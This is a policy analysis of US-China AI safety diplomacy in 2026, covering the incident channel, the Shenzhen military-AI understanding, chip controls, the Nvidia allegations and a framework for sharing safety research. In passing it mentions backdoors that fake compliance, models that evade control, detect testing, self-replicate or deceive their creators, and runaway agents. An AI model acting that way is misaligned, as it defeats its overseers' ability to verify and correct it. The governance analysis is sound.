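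Both leaders had made clear they did not want much more. Before the summit, Trump said that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of managing AI for good and keeping it under human control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

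### Testing practices and the November session

Bessent was more ambitious in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts had not mentioned testing. Bessent did not say how detailed the exchange would be, and his expectation does not prove that China had agreed to it.

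In the Treasury's text of the speech, Bessent presented the AI talks as part of a general argument for keeping economic ties. He said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", and listed the AI dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The trade board moved faster than the incident channel, holding its first meeting by video on 13 November. Four days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

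In mid-November the channel was best described as a plan, and it was unclear how firmly the two governments had agreed to it. In September both had said that they would "establish" a channel. After the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to "explore" a way of notifying each other, with unclear scope and operation. The change may only reflect a reporter's loose wording, but it also fits the lack of any announced staff or procedures.

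Only one known report, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gives a date for the next session of the dialogue. It said the two sides had confirmed the session for 27 November and had prepared the agenda and list of participants over several rounds, online and in person. As of 4 December there was no known account of the session from either government, so it is unclear whether it took place. The two sides may have postponed it or held it quietly, or it may have received little coverage. Officials may also have discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, as Bessent had predicted in September. But if they planned another session for eight days later, they evidently did not regard Shenzhen as the promised round.

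### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

The understanding rests on Bessent's account. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese version from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it does not mention military decisions, and Chinese officials had used the same general phrase for months. Trump told reporters that the leaders had agreed on "joint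 guardrails" and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he gave no details. He may have been referring to the military understanding, the incident channel or something else.

Bessent's wording also leaves unclear what the leaders accepted. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. An automatic gun that chose its own targets and shot down incoming missiles within seconds would break the first rule, but it would comply with the third if an officer had ordered the operation in which it fired.

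All of these versions cover more than the pledge Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments put the Lima pledge in writing, so each can quote it to the other. If a Chinese general later denied that Xi had agreed to anything in Shenzhen, American officials could cite little except Bessent's interview.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He agreed with the idea behind the understanding, but warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions must remain with people. A rule that only requires a human to be "involved" would not prevent this. The United States was also expanding its use of AI and drones, and on 30 September Secretary of War Pete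 Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for that purpose.

Neither country's plans clearly violate the Shenzhen understanding, partly because it requires so little. In February both governments had declined to endorse the much more detailed A Coruña declaration. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which is true in the sense that neither side gave up any chips, models or military secrets.

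### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on chips. Existing controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips directly, but a company could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad. It could send its data over the internet, train a model there and download the finished weights without any chip entering China. The new interim rule restricts this remote access and tightens scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. On 17 November Beijing said it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

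The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to a Bloomberg report that Mint carried. Bessent's department was therefore restricting China's computing power while he led the talks on AI safety. He argued that American companies had to stay at the frontier because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the race would not affect the agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was developing its own.

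The rule was separate from the AI dialogue, so China could object to it without withdrawing from the talks. A Chinese official could still take the rule's timing as proof that Washington talks about safety while trying to hold China back.

The Chinese government protested on 17 November, then left chip restrictions out of its account of the leaders' meeting two days later. In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, Xi had complained to Biden in person about American technology controls, and both complaints became public. He may have complained privately to Trump as well. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that the omission was unsurprising because Beijing was emphasising the general direction of relations.

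### The allegations about Nvidia

Some American officials suspected that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a businesswoman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to gather information and influence his thinking on chip sales, NDTV Profit reported. The suspicion became public on 29 October. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer based in Singapore. American officials were already examining whether the company had helped Chinese buyers get around chip restrictions.

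Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion about her alleged intelligence role. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation "groundless" and "a smear". Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised its trade secrets or American national security. On 12 November the company announced Huang's immediate resignation and made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Nvidia did not publicly give the reason for the resignation, so it is not evidence that China obtained any secrets.

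The public evidence for the suspicion is thin and second-hand. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also Trump's national security adviser, oversaw a classified memo dated 30 March that drew on a CIA report. A person familiar with it told the Washington Post that Rubio had stated the agency's findings more assertively than the agency had. A former official who worked on chip policy said that some of Trump's security team wanted to destroy Huang's influence over the president, which Huang had used to argue for more sales to China. Officials with that motive could still be right about the intelligence, but their claim should be treated like the claims about distillation, as an American allegation that Beijing denies.

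Even if the allegation proved correct, the case would resemble Linwei Ding's more than a leak from a safety meeting. The alleged agent would have reached her target through business and personal contact, partly to change American decisions on chip sales. Keeping Chinese officials out of a dialogue on AI accidents would not have stopped her. The case does show that executives can also reveal valuable information, and one who knows a company's plans and advises a president may be a better target than an engineer or a delegate.

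### Why the allegations did not stop the talks

The Trump administration knew of the suspicion when it began the AI talks. Officials had already briefed Trump on the intelligence when Rubio discussed it with him on the way to Beijing in May, before Huang boarded the president's plane. Huang also attended the Washington summit in September. After the allegations became public, Bessent said they had not come up in the meeting with Xi, and Trump said he had not raised them.

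Accusations of spying ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in 1999. Those exchanges were more vulnerable than the 2026 talks because they brought weapons scientists together, and critics could plausibly suspect that secrets had leaked through earlier visits. In September 2026, trade officials met in a bank to arrange a warning line. No known part of those talks gave a Chinese engineer access to an American model or chip design, so the allegations about Nvidia gave opponents little reason to demand an end to the talks.

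The two governments had also agreed only to exchange views and to set up a channel with no published threshold, staff or procedures, so ending the talks would not have improved security. Their survival is therefore weak evidence about how a joint test of models would fare. If American and Chinese engineers had already been comparing detailed testing methods in October, critics would have immediately asked what China had learned from the Americans.

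The presidents had strong reasons to avoid a quarrel. They had planned four meetings for 2026, the last at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Their wish to avoid a quarrel protected the dialogue from the Nvidia affair, but it also makes the dialogue depend on two people. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they create institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. An incident channel needs this independence more than most institutions do, because the two governments may need the channel most when their leaders are not on good terms. In 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same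 with AI talks.

Triolo thought that a channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. An alert about a runaway agent might reveal what a company's unreleased model can do, and a government that feared this might send a vague warning or none.

The greater danger to the talks may come from Congress. After the allegations, lawmakers who wanted tighter chip controls tried to attach three proposals to the annual defence bill. One would let Congress block some export licences for advanced chips, another would require chip tracking to combat smuggling, and the third would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. None of the proposals concerns the AI dialogue, but Trump's party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections, and Zhu warned that the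 affair could revive anti-China sentiment in Washington. A congressional inquiry into Nvidia could also spread to other contacts with China, as the Cox committee's inquiry spread from satellite launches to the weapons laboratories.

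## Which safety research rivals could share

Bessent did not say which testing practices he expected American and Chinese officials to exchange. Some safety research would make a rival's models more capable if shared, while some would teach the rival almost nothing it could use for other purposes. In April 2025 Bucknall and colleagues published a detailed attempt to distinguish the two kinds.

### Four risks in four areas

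Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a government that works with a rival on AI safety. The joint work may advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It may help the rival more than the government itself, which mainly worries whoever is ahead. It may expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's computer networks to estimate how much damage AI could do to them. It may also let a hostile partner do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

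The paper assesses these risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true or whether parties are complying with an agreement. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure is the computers and software that researchers use for safety work. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table lists the paper's grades and summarizes its reasons.

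| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and rarely improves it | Minimal: partners can check only properties that both already know about | Minimal to moderate: some methods require details of the hardware | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance |
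| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what everyone knows | Minimal: partners can leave out national security subjects | Minimal: nobody handles a model, though countries may push standards that suit them |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help to build stronger models | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own models, but partners might notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe their existing systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
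| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: ways of drawing out a model's skill may improve it slightly | Minimal to moderate: a rival may learn those techniques | Moderate: tests on weapons or hacking need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testers get access to a model, but would probably not go wholly unnoticed |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. In verification, the partners can agree beforehand on what they will reveal. For example, if a company states which data it used to train a model, a verifier only has to confirm or refute the statement, while an evaluator might try to discover what the data were. Protocols are easier still because the partners mostly write down what both already know.

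The paper also notes exceptions. Formal verification, mathematically proving that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about. Some work on evaluations is fairly harmless, such as research into whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data. Researchers can also share general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, without describing any sensitive national system.

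Bucknall and colleagues suggest several protocols, including a common definition of an AI incident, which the planned US-China incident channel would need. They also suggest a common standard for protecting model weights, under which each company would keep its own security arrangements secret. Helping a rival in this way would make the rival's weights harder for a government's own spies to steal, a drawback that none of the four risks covers. This drawback would be small for the United States, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

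The grades are expert judgements, and the paper does not count past leaks or define "moderate" in numbers. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese experts might worry more about foreign inspectors in a data centre. The grades also differ little between areas. Verification and evaluations get the same grade for the chance that a partner does harm, and no grade is higher than moderate.

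### How training on human feedback improves a model

A capability gain is an improvement in what a model can do that arises as a by-product of safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can produce one. In its usual form, the developer has a model write two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, which scores answers to predict which one people will prefer. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). A one-point lead gives a probability of about 73 percent, and a three-point lead about 95 percent. The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score well.

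The procedure works the same way whatever people mean by "better". The model learns to refuse if people prefer answers that refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, and it learns to program if they prefer code that runs. Developers usually want both, so a government that taught a rival this procedure to make the rival's models refuse more reliably would also help it build a more useful product.

The basic procedure for training a model on human judgements has been public for years, so explaining it would reveal little. The sensitive parts are what companies keep private, such as their instructions to the people who judge answers, the judgements themselves, and techniques that stop a model from earning high scores with bad answers. It may be possible to share only some of these. *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper by Dai and colleagues at Peking University that Bucknall and colleagues cite, describes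 collecting judgements about helpfulness and harm separately and training a scoring model for each. A company could give a partner its judgements about harm and keep the ones about helpfulness. The partner would still gain commercially, because a company can release a safer model sooner and to more customers.

### The parts of a biological weapons test

Parts of a single test can also differ in sensitivity. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to compare how they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could exchange the results, the questions, or the method of drawing out the model's skill.

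The result is usually the safest part of a test to share because it contains no biological details and does not explain how the company trained the model. If the model is already on sale, the other institute may be able to run its own test. Results for an unreleased model are more sensitive because they show how far the company has come, though "below the agreed limit" reveals less than an exact score. Some Chinese results are already public. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a platform that independently evaluates frontier models. In May 2026 its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

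The questions used to test a model for a dangerous skill are more sensitive. Good questions cover the steps that an amateur would get wrong, so a would-be attacker could learn from them what to study. Writing them takes specialist knowledge that governments guard. A developer who had the questions could also train a model on them, which would make the test worthless, or use the test scores as a guide while building a model with that skill.

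The elicitation method is the part of a safety test most useful to a competitor, because the same techniques can improve a model's other skills. They may include carefully worded instructions, extra tools, many attempts at each question or some additional training. Officials worried about Chinese competition therefore have more reason to protect the method than the questions, though officials worried about terrorists may consider the questions more dangerous.

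A test result is less informative when the method is secret. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers did not try hard enough, and an outsider who sees only the result can't tell which. The partners could describe their methods in general terms, as the network of testing institutes did in its July 2026 guide, and keep their best techniques secret.

Rivals would also have to agree on what they were measuring. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that a Chinese government-linked institute's 2024 benchmark classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American policy at the time focused on how much a model would help someone make a weapon, beyond what was already available on the internet. A Chinese "pass" might therefore mean only that the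 model avoids certain words. Officials could agree on definitions in a protocol before either country's institute shared test questions or methods.

### When sharing pays the leader

Bucknall and colleagues did not try to estimate the benefits of cooperation, so their grades cannot tell a government whether to share anything. The country that is ahead has to weigh safety against its lead. Sharing pays if

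*fall in the chance of a foreign accident × harm the accident would do at home > chance that the rival gains × cost of that gain.*

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a Chinese model has a 4 percent chance of causing a serious accident in the next five years, and the accident would do $500 billion of harm in the United States. An American safety method would halve that chance if Chinese developers used it, and there is a 50 percent chance that they would. Sharing the method would therefore reduce the expected chance of an accident by one percentage point, which is worth $5 billion. There is also a 10 percent chance that the method would make Chinese models more capable, which would cost the United States $20 billion in lost sales and military advantage. That expected cost is $2 billion, less than the expected benefit, so the United States should share the method.

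| Invented case | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Does sharing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $5 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Chinese developers have only a 10% chance of using the method | $1 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The chance of a capability gain is 50% | $5 billion | $10 billion | No |
| A capability gain would cost $1 trillion | $5 billion | $100 billion | No |
| A gain would cost $1 trillion, but its chance is 0.1% | $5 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

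With the other starting assumptions unchanged, the answer reverses if the chance that Chinese developers use the method falls below 20 percent, the chance of a capability gain rises above 25 percent, or the cost of such a gain exceeds $50 billion. People probably disagree most about that cost. Someone who believes that the first company to automate AI research will win everything may put it in the trillions. That person could still support a shared definition of an incident, which has almost no chance of improving a model, but would be right to refuse to share a powerful testing technique.

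The calculation leaves out some effects. A method that helps a rival release stronger models sooner could raise the chance of an accident. The rival might also have discovered the method by itself, in which case sharing it does less good and less harm. China faces a similar calculation, since American models can cause accidents too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

The benefit of sharing a safeguard also depends on how easily users can remove it. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for developing shared safety practices with China, citing an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. But teaching its developer, Moonshot, to train better refusals might achieve little, because people who download an open-weight model can remove its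 safeguards fairly easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that carefully filtering the training data is the safeguard hardest to remove after release. A filter that removes weapons material before training would therefore be better to share. It is also unlikely to make a model more capable, though a weapon-maker could use a detailed list of what to remove as a guide to what to read.

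### Topics that both countries already write about

Cooperation also requires a subject that both governments care about. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for such subjects in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, reading them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages about risks or ways of governing AI, then graded how much the two countries agreed. Agreement was "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of the material pointed to different understandings.

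| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users cannot see how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and officials |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; attacking a model to find flaws |
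| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; trial schemes |

Reliability is a convenient subject because both countries care about it and companies can discuss it using few military secrets. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that talks on technical standards cover only commercial product safety, not national security. They also suggest including Chinese companies in an American-led industry coalition that develops labels showing where a picture or recording came from.

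Rivals would find it harder to share research on dangerous capabilities, the subject that most concerned governments at Bletchley Park. Chinese and American documents overlapped fairly well on chemical and biological weapons, but concern about persuasion and about models that evade human control was much stronger in the American ones. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments directly discuss tests for these capabilities, including which results would count as a red line. They also recommend talks on keeping advanced AI away from criminals and terrorists, since documents from both countries stressed the need to protect model weights from theft.

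The study is already dated, because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024 and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. They also point out that a subject on which both countries agree is not necessarily the most valuable one to discuss. A concern that appears in both countries' documents may not lead to much cooperation, while an agreement on models that escape human control might be very valuable because it is hard to reach.

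The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists what its more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider the most urgent problems in safety research. The contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as government institutes and universities. Their priorities include harder tests of hacking ability, shared reporting of serious cyber incidents, and tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. They think sharing much of what researchers learn would often have "little to no competitive cost", but they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

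The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. The comparison fits sharing a definition of an incident better than sharing a testing technique that also improves a model. It also fits rival countries less well, because Boeing and Airbus come from allied ones.

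The 2025 edition cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on certain risk evaluations, verification mechanisms and standards, although they had judged evaluations harder to share than the other two. The word "certain" may reconcile the two texts, since nobody claims every test is too sensitive to share. Their general agreement is not independent confirmation, because Mindermann was a lead writer of the 2026 edition and also worked on the Bucknall paper, as did Siddiqui.

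None of this work shows what most researchers in the two countries think. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising ways to reduce them, but warns that the answers would currently be contradictory.

### What researchers already publish together

American and Chinese scientists work together far more than their governments do. In AI as a whole, they are the most common international pair, accounting for about 12.4 percent of the collaboration measured in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers. China was still first in 2022, their last complete year of data, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

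American-Chinese collaboration is less common in some subjects and at some conferences. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 13 joint American-Chinese papers, against 29 American-British ones. Knight, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, reported for WIRED that 141 papers at this leading AI conference involved collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 out of 4,497 in 2024. The share fell from about 3.0 to 2.7 percent.

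Broader studies also suggest that collaboration is declining in relative terms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million publications and placed the peak of international AI collaboration in 2017 to 2021, followed by a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022 to 2025. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* finds a similar separation in more than seven million papers on 74 technologies. Because the two countries publish so much, they can still be each other's most common partner even as their research becomes more separate.

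Joint work may also produce better science. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues report in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint papers have more impact, though this may be because stronger researchers attract foreign partners more easily.

Co-authorship shows that scientists from rival countries can work together on material they intend to publish. It is much weaker evidence that companies could safely exchange unpublished methods, because authors leave out whatever their employers or governments want to protect. Co-authorship counts also do not show whether an author privately told a colleague more than the paper contains.

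### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists have also agreed on what governments should do. The best-known series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The organisers' page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI based in Canada, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed both the Beijing and Venice statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

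The IDAIS statements are more specific than the governments' declarations. In 2023 the participants asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to the extracts in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing they proposed red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they asked states to support independent research on verification, as summarised in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They also wanted developers to show their own governments that a model would not cross the red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

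These statements are a form of coordination, so they are strong evidence of shared concern but weak evidence that joint technical work would be safe. The signatories also chose to attend a meeting about extreme risks, so they may be more worried than most of their colleagues.

Other unofficial work has been closer to government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a Tsinghua centre have discussed AI and national security since 2019 and have produced a shared glossary. MacCarthy and Schonander write that these meetings helped prepare the 2024 Geneva talks. In 2026 the dialogue also led to a Brookings report on the dangers of criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups using AI, one of the subjects Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended.

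China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* gives several reasons why this work survived a political freeze. The technical risks are shared, many of the researchers know one another, and no body assesses AI risks as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. But the essay notes that the research rarely reaches policymakers, and it suggests turning findings into standards, briefing officials regularly and moving researchers into government jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) now partly makes up for the lack of an assessment body. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated advisers for it, and over 100 experts contributed.

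Rivalry also affects unofficial talks. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, participants in recent talks told the Financial Times that both sides feared systems that could escape human control, but technological competition made it harder to agree on safeguards. Xiao, whose institute at Tsinghua took part, said Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States, but Amodei's essay on slowing development seemed to leave less room for cooperation. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao said accusations of distillation created security worries and political pressure that hindered cooperation on advanced technology.

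### Whether any sharing helps the follower

Sceptics may answer that sorting safety research into safer and riskier kinds is pointless. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* reports that President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. The country that is behind usually has more to learn, so even an equal exchange could narrow the gap. A safety method that does not improve a model's abilities could still let a Chinese company release the model sooner, or move its safety engineers to other work.

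The last objection, that sharing frees Chinese engineers for other work, holds only if they would otherwise have done the safety work themselves. If not, nobody changes jobs, and the American method may prevent an accident.

The history of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing gives sceptics better support. Bill Gates set it up in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Bucknall and colleagues write that foreign joint ventures like this one significantly boosted China's technology industry. Developers around the world benefited too, adopting residual networks, a design that a team at the laboratory introduced in 2015 and that made it practical to train much deeper models. The laboratory did general AI research, which advances capabilities much more than a protocol for reporting accidents does.

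Another reply is that China's progress has depended mainly on its own efforts. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) finds that learning from foreigners played a secondary role in the growth of Chinese AI research, and that Chinese scientists were first authors on more than 75 percent of joint papers with Americans after 2018. First authorship usually indicates who did most of the work, but not who learned the most. The study also predates the disputes over distillation, which doesn't require joint research.

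Much of what China could learn from American companies is already public. *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, Knight's WIRED article, reports that 292 of the conference papers with authors from Chinese institutions featured the transformer, a model design published by Google researchers, and 106 used Meta's Llama models. Americans also benefit from Chinese openness. Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with authors from American organisations. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who also worked on the Siddiqui study, told WIRED that the two countries' AI ecosystems were "inextricably enmeshed" and that both benefited.

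A shared definition of an incident would add almost nothing to this flow of ideas, so refusing to discuss one would do little to protect the American lead. The sceptics have a much stronger case against sharing unpublished techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, or the judgements a company has collected about which answers are most helpful. Both would help a competitor directly, and the American company could not take them back if relations worsened.

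## How research could be shared without handing over secrets

American and Chinese researchers can already share almost anything they are willing to publish. Sharing privately with a rival is harder, because both countries' export laws are stricter about private exchanges and the two governments have no testing site or equipment that both trust. In a pilot published in November 2026, testers ran secret questions on a secret model without either side handing its material to the other. But the partners were on good terms, and they relied on American chips in an American company's data centre.

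### What the law allows

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. They do not apply to the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers are free to publish them and intend to, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. An American laboratory can therefore publish a new way of training models to refuse dangerous requests, and Chinese developers can use it, and neither needs a licence. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* mention encryption software as an exception.

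Once researchers decide to keep a result private, the export rules can apply to it. Whether they then need a licence to show it to a Chinese colleague depends on the technology and on who employs her. They may need one even if she is in the United States, because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. According to a BIS guide, the rule exempts lawful permanent residents of the US.

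The exclusion for published research is therefore poorly suited to careful sharing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California tells its scientists that they lose the exclusion if they accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of team members. An American-Chinese project that screened its members by nationality and shared its findings only among them would be more cautious than open publication, but might need more permission. Government review before publication could partly solve this problem. Researchers who volunteer for this review keep the exclusion if they follow its outcome, so officials could remove a dangerous detail from a joint paper without turning the rest into a controlled export.

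The Biden administration introduced a control specifically on model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Other restrictions, such as those on blacklisted organisations, remain. The rule that removed the control also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips once a data centre gives them more than 12 million points of computing power on an official measure, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 such chips. Testing one finished model should need far fewer.

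The US-China science and technology agreement does not help with sharing AI research. The two governments renewed it in Beijing on 13 December 2024 for five years, backdated to August. It covers fields such as climate, geology and influenza data but excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors (Lan, 2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). It now covers only basic research, according to McKenzie (2024) in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*. The State Department said the agreement "does not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

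An official who used the agreement to define an AI incident would be working against its obvious purpose, even though someone could argue that such a definition develops no technology. A separate text would be simpler, and the agreement offers a model for one. About 30 protocols between individual agencies and 40 sub-agreements accompany it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement*. An incident protocol could take a similar form under the AI dialogue.

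China also restricts the technology and data that leave the country. Its export restrictions cover recommendation algorithms and some speech-recognition methods. Under the Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules, an organisation must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. In March 2024 the internet regulator exempted data from academic cooperation, provided they include no personal or important data. Scores from a test of a commercial chatbot would probably qualify, but records of an attack on a power grid would not. A 2021 regulation also forbids anyone to give details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. The counter-espionage law, which China widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a phrase so broad that a cautious researcher might refuse even a lawful exchange.

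### Four grades of sharing

Officials could sort each piece of research into one of four grades. Neither government is known to use such a scheme for AI safety talks, though companies and weapons laboratories have long sorted their secrets in similar ways.

| Grade | What it could cover | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Definitions of an incident, general testing methods, joint software | Criminals can read it too |
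| Share with named partners | Details of a safeguard, less dangerous test questions, incident reports | Partners may pass it on, and it may need an export licence |
| Share only the result | Whether an unreleased model stayed below an agreed limit | The receiver cannot see how the owner got the result |
| Withhold | Weights, training methods, the best elicitation techniques, most biological weapons questions | The rival may lack an equivalent protection |

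Officials should grade the sensitivity of each part of a project separately, as with the parts of a biological weapons test. They could lower a grade later, for instance once a model is on sale and anyone can test it, but raising a grade after a partner has read the material would be of little use.

Even research on verification may need to be sorted by sensitivity before it is shared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, warns that such work could help people evade the restrictions. A sound method should still work even if someone trying to cheat has read about it, so publishing the general design is usually reasonable, but inspectors should keep secret which records they plan to check.

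A named partner may be unable to keep a promise of secrecy if a government demands the data. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and American courts and agencies can also compel companies to hand over data. Each side should therefore assume that the other's government can obtain anything shared with a company or university there. The second grade suits material whose exposure would be tolerable, such as the details of an accident that is over.

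### Hosts, vetting and shared tools

A third country could host a joint test. Singapore is an obvious candidate because it has already worked with both American and Chinese institutions. But the November 2026 rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, with exceptions for certain American-linked parties, so Washington could limit the host's supply. A host that stored both sides' secrets would also attract spies. It would be safer for the host to provide the building, guards and independent observers, and keep no copies of anything.

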